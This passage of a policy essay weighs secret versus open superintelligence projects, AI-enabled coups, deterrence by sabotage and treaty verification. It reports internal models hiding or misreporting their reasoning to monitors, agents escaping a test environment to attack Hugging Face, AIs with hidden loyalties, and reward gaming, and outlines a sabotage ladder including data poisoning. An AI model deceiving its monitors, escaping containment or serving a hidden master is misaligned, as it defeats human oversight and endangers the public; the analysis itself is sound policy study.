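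The route can fail even when employees follow it. In August 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence held it back on Justice Department advice, and Congress received it only in late September, after the inspector general had told the committees that it existed. An agency can also withdraw an employee's security clearance, which usually ends the job. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the board hearing federal workers' appeals could not review the merits of such a decision.

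Much of the whistleblower protection for the project's staff would depend on which agency ran it. A separate law protects employees of ordinary defence contractors who report a substantial danger to public health or safety to Congress or an inspector general, but it doesn't apply to contracts for the intelligence agencies. A researcher at a merged AI company might therefore lose that protection if the government gave the contract to the NSA.

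*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group might use such a project to seize power. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running, and an attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do this work would remove the need to persuade anyone. The paper describes AI workers openly built to obey one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties that ordinary testing misses, and a few insiders who alone can use the most dangerous AI capabilities.

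Secrecy would make all of these easier, because fewer people would know whom the systems obeyed and even fewer could test them. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest systems. Katzke and Futerman similarly want an AI that puts constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, like a soldier who refuses an illegal order. They doubt that anyone would build one correctly in a secret race.

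NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance and requires military AI to respect the chain of command. The chain of command is a good safeguard against a rogue officer but a poor one against a leader at the top. The memorandum also requires that suppliers be unable to switch off systems the military depends on, so a company that discovered an illegal use could not stop it.

### What companies already hide

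Companies also have secret models. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that mentioned "Model 2", a system more capable than Mythos 5 that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that staff used both models heavily for coding and generating data. The company raised its estimate of the risk that AI would pursue the wrong goals in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

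*Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 developers' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. The gap is partly innocent, because developers need weeks to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run. During those weeks, their staff also use the model to build its successor.

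The institute calls the result a loophole in government review. The June framework covers only models that a company plans to release to outsiders, so a developer can keep its best model to itself without breaking its commitments. Lutnick's export order named two models and did not mention later ones. A foreign employee of Anthropic who lost access to Mythos 5 that month could in principle have kept using something stronger, and the institute cites reports that Mythos's successor finished training in late June without controls. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, so the institute thinks officials know nothing about what it has built.

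The institute proposes three remedies. Officials could interpret the voluntary framework as covering internal models, the President could require companies to submit them, or companies could report to the government periodically, perhaps monthly, on their best models' test scores, computing power and weaknesses. Under the first two, a company would have to submit a model as soon as it equalled the company's previous best on the NSA's benchmark. That trigger is awkward because the benchmark is classified, so unless the NSA lets cleared employees run it, a company would have to submit every promising model to find out whether it was required to. Monthly reports look more practical, and officials would also learn about a model too dangerous for anyone to release. But the reports would go to the NSA and other agencies, not to the public.

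The institute's worry about staff is less well supported. It says that more than half the researchers at top companies are foreigners and that perhaps half of all researchers are unvetted Chinese citizens. If both figures were right, hardly any of the foreigners would be Indian, British or Canadian.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described internal models that were far stronger than the public ones and hard to contain in tests. Some of those models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. By November, staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

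Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from using it and foreign companies from copying its skills by querying it. It doesn't stop a model from escaping the company's own test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping a model internal can also help a company pull ahead, because the model speeds up the company's research while rivals cannot measure it.

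Company secrecy has been less strict than state secrecy, so the public has learned a good deal. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote on social media that the company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's August report disclosed embarrassing facts, including an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, which thezvi lists in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. Outside evaluators also see some confidential material. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, drew on an unpublished Anthropic document for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The review reported that the company's judgement of one model's capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

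The law does not guarantee any of this. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general or federal authorities, but not those who go to a reporter. A company can still dismiss and sue employees. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the charge and said he had earlier complained to the board about weak security. Two months after his dismissal, he published his essay. A scientist with access to the most sensitive classified information would have had to submit such an essay to government reviewers before publishing it.

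### Would a state project be more accountable?

In principle, a state project would answer to more people than a company does. Voters choose the President, Congress controls the money, and inspectors general can demand documents. A company's directors answer chiefly to its investors, so Aschenbrenner is right that citizens have no say in what a chief executive does with a dangerous model. If one company gained a decisive military advantage, that would be a strong reason for the state to step in.

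Those controls need information. After the November report, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the worried employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Congress could call them to a public hearing now. If they worked on a classified project, they could testify only behind closed doors to members the executive branch had agreed to brief, and speaking to a reporter might be a crime.

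A merger would also end the checks that companies provide on each other and on the government. In 2026, two rival companies each found weaknesses in encryption, which made both discoveries more believable. When the Defense Department punished Anthropic, the company sued and won. Anthropic is now publicly traded, so investors can sue if it hides a serious risk from them, and federal law protects employees who report securities fraud. A laboratory inside the executive branch would have no competitors or shareholders, and nobody with both the knowledge and the legal standing to object.

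A secret national project would therefore probably be less accountable than the companies are now, and they are not very accountable. An openly declared project might be more accountable than either. Congress could publish its purpose, the Senate could confirm its leaders, as Aschenbrenner suggested, and cleared outside evaluators could report to members of both parties. Model weights and methods would remain secret. Congress could insist on these terms because a president could not get trillions of dollars without its vote. Congress would have less influence over a smaller project that a president started under the Defense Production Act and paid for from existing military budgets.

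## Deterrence and verified agreements between rivals

A government that can't see how close a rival's secret project is to superintelligence might guess wrong and attack. Some strategists want states to openly threaten to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead. Others want rivals to agree on limits and check that everyone keeps them. Either plan fails if the rivals can't see enough of each other's work.

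### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Like Katzke and Futerman, they thought a superintelligence project would give rivals a strong reason to sabotage it before it was finished. They wanted the threat of sabotage to become a stable system of deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff.

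Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but a state practising MAIM would strike first, at a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur doesn't have to admit responsibility, since the rival loses the work either way.

A state can escalate its attacks in steps, each giving its rival a chance to back down before the next. It begins by spying on the rival's laboratories. If it finds something alarming, it can turn to covert sabotage, for example by paying an insider to corrupt the training data so that the finished model performs badly. Next comes an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes on the building, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*,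 adds the assassination of leading researchers and, at the extreme, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the United States. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

A state can climb this ladder sensibly only if it knows roughly how close its rival is to superintelligence and if sabotage would work. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that this calls for an odd level of security, with AI projects secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough that a foreign state could still watch and damage them. Governments and companies trying to protect model weights from Chinese spies are therefore weakening MAIM. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want companies to reach the top of Rand's five-level security scale.

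### The criticisms and the replies

Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. He calls this an "intelligence recursion" and expects it to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and interfere. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that drawing the line there leaves the response until the last possible moment. A company can also approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Moving the line earlier doesn't help much, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so an earlier line would catch ordinary commercial products.

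Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. They add that a small early attack would show the rival where the line was.

If full automation of AI research is the red line, crossing it would be harder to detect than an attack on a power grid, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas AI takes over research gradually. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI systems were beginning to improve their successors across the industry, including at his own company, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The companies are moving towards full automation, and a foreign government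 can't easily tell how close they are.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11 percent of an AI project's chips, a training run planned for 90 days would take 101. Chips spread across many sites, types and operators would be even harder to disable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier training now needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too big and hot to bury easily. A state could disperse or harden its computing hardware, but that would slow it in the race. This is one of their better replies, though it depends on frontier models continuing to need so much hardware.

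Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can watch chips, data centres and computing power but could miss progress that comes from better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, which it had trained for much less than leading American models cost. An intelligence agency that only counted chips would have missed that advance. It could also see China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence.

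Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but a wrong estimate does more harm when a government has promised to attack on the basis of its estimates.

High stakes can make an early strike tempting even when a rival is unlikely to succeed. Suppose American officials rate the harm from a limited attack and China's retaliation at 20, and the harm from Chinese domination at 300. If they see a 10 percent chance that China is about to succeed, the expected harm of waiting is 30, so they attack. At 5 percent it is 15, so they hold back. The threshold is about 7 percent, and forecasting errors as large as those behind the missile gap could easily push their estimate past it. Arnold adds that each side may also worry that the other is afraid enough to attack. A government that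 expects a strike because its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence has a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to check on it. They want governments to discuss red lines in advance, agree on the order of steps in the escalation ladder, and let each other verify what AI projects are doing. MIRI finds this circular because, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

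In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a simpler problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that continuing would still be expensive, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection, and that refusing all talks as well would reveal its intentions to its rivals.

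Their reply shows how threats could slow a race, but not that threats would end it. In exercises that MIRI describes, players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides kept building, but more slowly. People who want more time for safety research might welcome that result, provided the sabotage never led to war.

There is also disagreement about whether one country could get far enough ahead to justify such measures. Wildeford and Delaney questioned this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, arguing that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

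Delaney later put numbers on the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen. The estimates are personal judgements, and lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15 percent, while raising each by ten would increase it to 39 percent.

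Researchers at Rand have proposed less violent ways to keep the peace. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the US AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks, so that a rival would gain little by attacking. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which relies on each side's data centres staying easy to damage.

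### When to show a weapon and when to hide it

A threat deters only if the rival believes it, but revealing a secret capability also tells the rival what to defend against, which can make some weapons useless. The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long examined this tradeoff in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), drawing on Cold War cases such as American tracking of Soviet submarines. In their account, a state gains most by revealing a capability that the rival can't easily counter or that the state can replace, and does better to hide one that is unique and easy to counter.

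Suppose American hackers have planted code in the cooling system of China's largest AI data centre. The code would be worth 100 in a crisis, and officials put the chance of a crisis at 10 percent, so keeping it secret is worth 10 on average. Revealing it would make China more cautious, which is worth 4. But Chinese engineers would then remove the code and close similar holes, leaving a tenth of the average value, or 1. Revealing the code is worth 5, so the Americans should keep it secret.

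Suppose they also have an AI model that finds a new way in within days whenever China closes the old one. Revealing the code would then leave 80 percent of its value, or 8. Adding the 4 for deterrence gives 12, which is more than the 10 the code is worth if kept secret. AI that finds flaws quickly could therefore make governments more willing to demonstrate their cyberattacks, as long as they trust it to keep finding more.

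Missiles don't pose the same difficulty, because China can't move a data centre out of range after a warning. A government trying to make its threats believable would find violent attacks easiest to demonstrate and covert sabotage, which is supposed to come first, hardest. Keeping access to a rival's systems secret can also cause trouble. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems, and both sides might expect to win.

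MAIM also gives the leading country a reason to hide its progress. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to make others fear it, but a government close to superintelligence would want its rivals to think it was far behind, since looking strong would invite sabotage. Arnold expects states in that position to spread false information playing down their own work.

### Inspections that help an attacker

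An agreement on limits would let each state see a rival's work without stealing the information. If inspectors could go everywhere, neither state would have to trust the other, because the inspectors would catch any cheating at once. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom make such deals, even though arming is expensive, because inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also see enough to help their own side attack.

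Coe and Vaynman model a state that is tempted to arm and a rival that watches it. The deal gives the first state some benefit, S, which it loses if the rival finds it cheating. Secret arming costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ (the Greek letter lambda). Success brings a gain of G compared with getting caught, and the rival then learns of it anyway. If the attempt fails, inspectors detect it with probability τ (tau). Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state keeps its word if

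[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the chance of discovery multiplied by what the state would lose. The right side is the average gain from cheating, minus its cost. Take S = 30, G = 50 and k = 1. If secret arming has a 30 percent chance of success, inspectors need to catch about 24 percent of failed attempts. If it has a 50 percent chance, they need to catch 60 percent. The faster a state could build the forbidden weapon, the more of its failed attempts inspectors need to catch. Limits on AI would therefore be harder to sustain if a laboratory can make a large advance in a few months.

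The second condition is that inspections must not reveal too much. Inspectors may learn where a base is weak, how good its other weapons are, or whom they might recruit as a spy. If they learn too much, their government gains more by attacking than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is high enough to catch cheating and low enough to be safe. Coe and Vaynman find that two states can always reach a deal when inspections reveal nothing of military use beyond whether each side is complying.

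No such level existed in Iraq's case. Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that didn't exist.

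States have had more success limiting weapons they can count from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could check, but not armies or air forces. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers in the SALT I agreement, once each could monitor the other well enough without inspectors. They accepted inspectors for the 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles, after officials came to see the security risk of inspections as mild. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. AI models are much closer to cyber weapons in both respects.

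The security risk of an inspection depends on where it takes place as well as on the weapon. The risk is lower in a country with a free press, at sites owned by civilian firms with no military role. American AI companies are civilian, but they also supply the Pentagon and hold unpublished attacks on encryption. A Chinese inspector looking for a forbidden training run at Anthropic might come across the discovery that the NSA won't describe.

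### Chips, electricity and checks inside data centres

Counting chips is the closest equivalent to counting warships. Only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, and governments could record who buys the chips. Hendrycks and Khoja also list location checks among the measures states could use. A trusted server could send a chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from the server. The rival learns where the chip is but nothing about what it is computing. Knowing the location could help with targeting, but satellites can already photograph large data centres.

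Electricity use is similarly safe to observe, and a state can estimate much of it without asking. But neither measure reliably distinguishes a data centre serving a chatbot to millions of customers from one training a dangerous successor. MIRI therefore wants governments to set the limit much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. This limit would be easier to monitor, but it would also hold back harmless uses of AI.

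Checks inside data centres could distinguish training from ordinary use. For example, a developer could deposit a digital fingerprint of its model at regular points during training. An inspector would later choose one segment of the run at random and watch the developer's chips repeat it. If the new fingerprint matched, the developer had probably described that segment honestly. The weights could stay in the building, but repeating the segment would require the training code and data, which rivals would want to see.

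Hendrycks and Khoja want AI systems to help with inspections. Such a system could in principle limit what the inspectors learn by reading the code and reporting only whether the developer had broken a rule. Both governments would have to trust the system, and neither would trust one that the other had built. Arnold objects that the MAIM proposal relies here on tools that don't exist yet and may arrive too late. An inspection tool also helps only if it improves checking more than it improves spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a study of new technology in arms control, cautions that better monitoring doesn't always make agreements easier, because the same information can give the observer a military advantage.

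In a September essay, Amodei suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Infobae reports that Anthropic would give desks, badges, company computers and direct access to employees to evaluators such as METR. They could publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. This is promising when the evaluators come from the company's own country or a friendly one, but it is hard to imagine Beijing giving an American evaluator the same access to DeepSeek.

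Amodei also wanted democracies to negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He compared this to the SALT treaties and thought it was at the edge of what was possible. SALT I worked because satellites could count missile silos. Satellites cannot detect AI improving itself, so a speed limit would need inspectors inside the laboratories, as the 1987 treaty needed them at missile sites, and those laboratories hold the companies' most valuable secrets.

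### Kaplan's figures and limits on computing

Governments that want a limit they can check from outside usually base it on the computing power used in training. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, many of them far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. That figure is the threshold in Biden's revoked order and one of the three in China's draft export rules. A treaty restricting only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of those models.

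Governments could lower the limit, but smaller runs are easier to hide. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days needs about 13,000 chips and 19 megawatts. A run of 10²⁵ needs about 1,300 chips and 2 megawatts, less than a large hospital might use. The limit would also have to keep falling. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to drop to about 10²⁵ within two years to stop equally capable models.

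Kaplan was answering Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed a speed limit based on pretraining loss. This number measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better base model. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach the model to write code or act as an agent. Kaplan set OpenAI's loss figures beside scores on a general index of ability:

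| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also expected developers to game the measure or rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan isn't a neutral judge, because Anthropic would have to follow whatever limit the industry chose, but OpenAI's own numbers support his main point.

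Kaplan prefers to combine several checks. Developers would test finished models for ability and for skill at evading monitoring. They would also track how much AI speeds up their research, let outside auditors work on their premises, and wait before using a new model internally to build the next one. These checks address what people fear about AI much more directly than a count of operations does. But nearly all of them need access to the model or the company, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies in full. Rivals could more easily agree on chip counts and a cap on the very largest training runs, but they should not treat this as a limit on ability.

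### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed starting with disclosure. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI, and said that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia.

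Reporting an incident reveals less than admitting an inspector. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, a report to other governments could describe how the agents escaped their test environment and which safeguard failed, without exposing weights or training methods. By Green and Long's reasoning, a government gives up little by describing a weakness it has already repaired. A government would be much slower to report an accident that revealed a secret cyber weapon.

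Disclosure is also the easiest promise to break, because other countries can't know about an accident that a government has kept inside a laboratory. Independent checks would help, but countries would resist international checks as they would any other inspection. In September, the United States and China set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and a G20 agreement could extend the practice to countries that have none. Burnham has indicated that Britain's own AI bill should wait until there are international principles, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). When the G20 negotiations begin, Britain may therefore have no dedicated AI law that sets out what companies must disclose.
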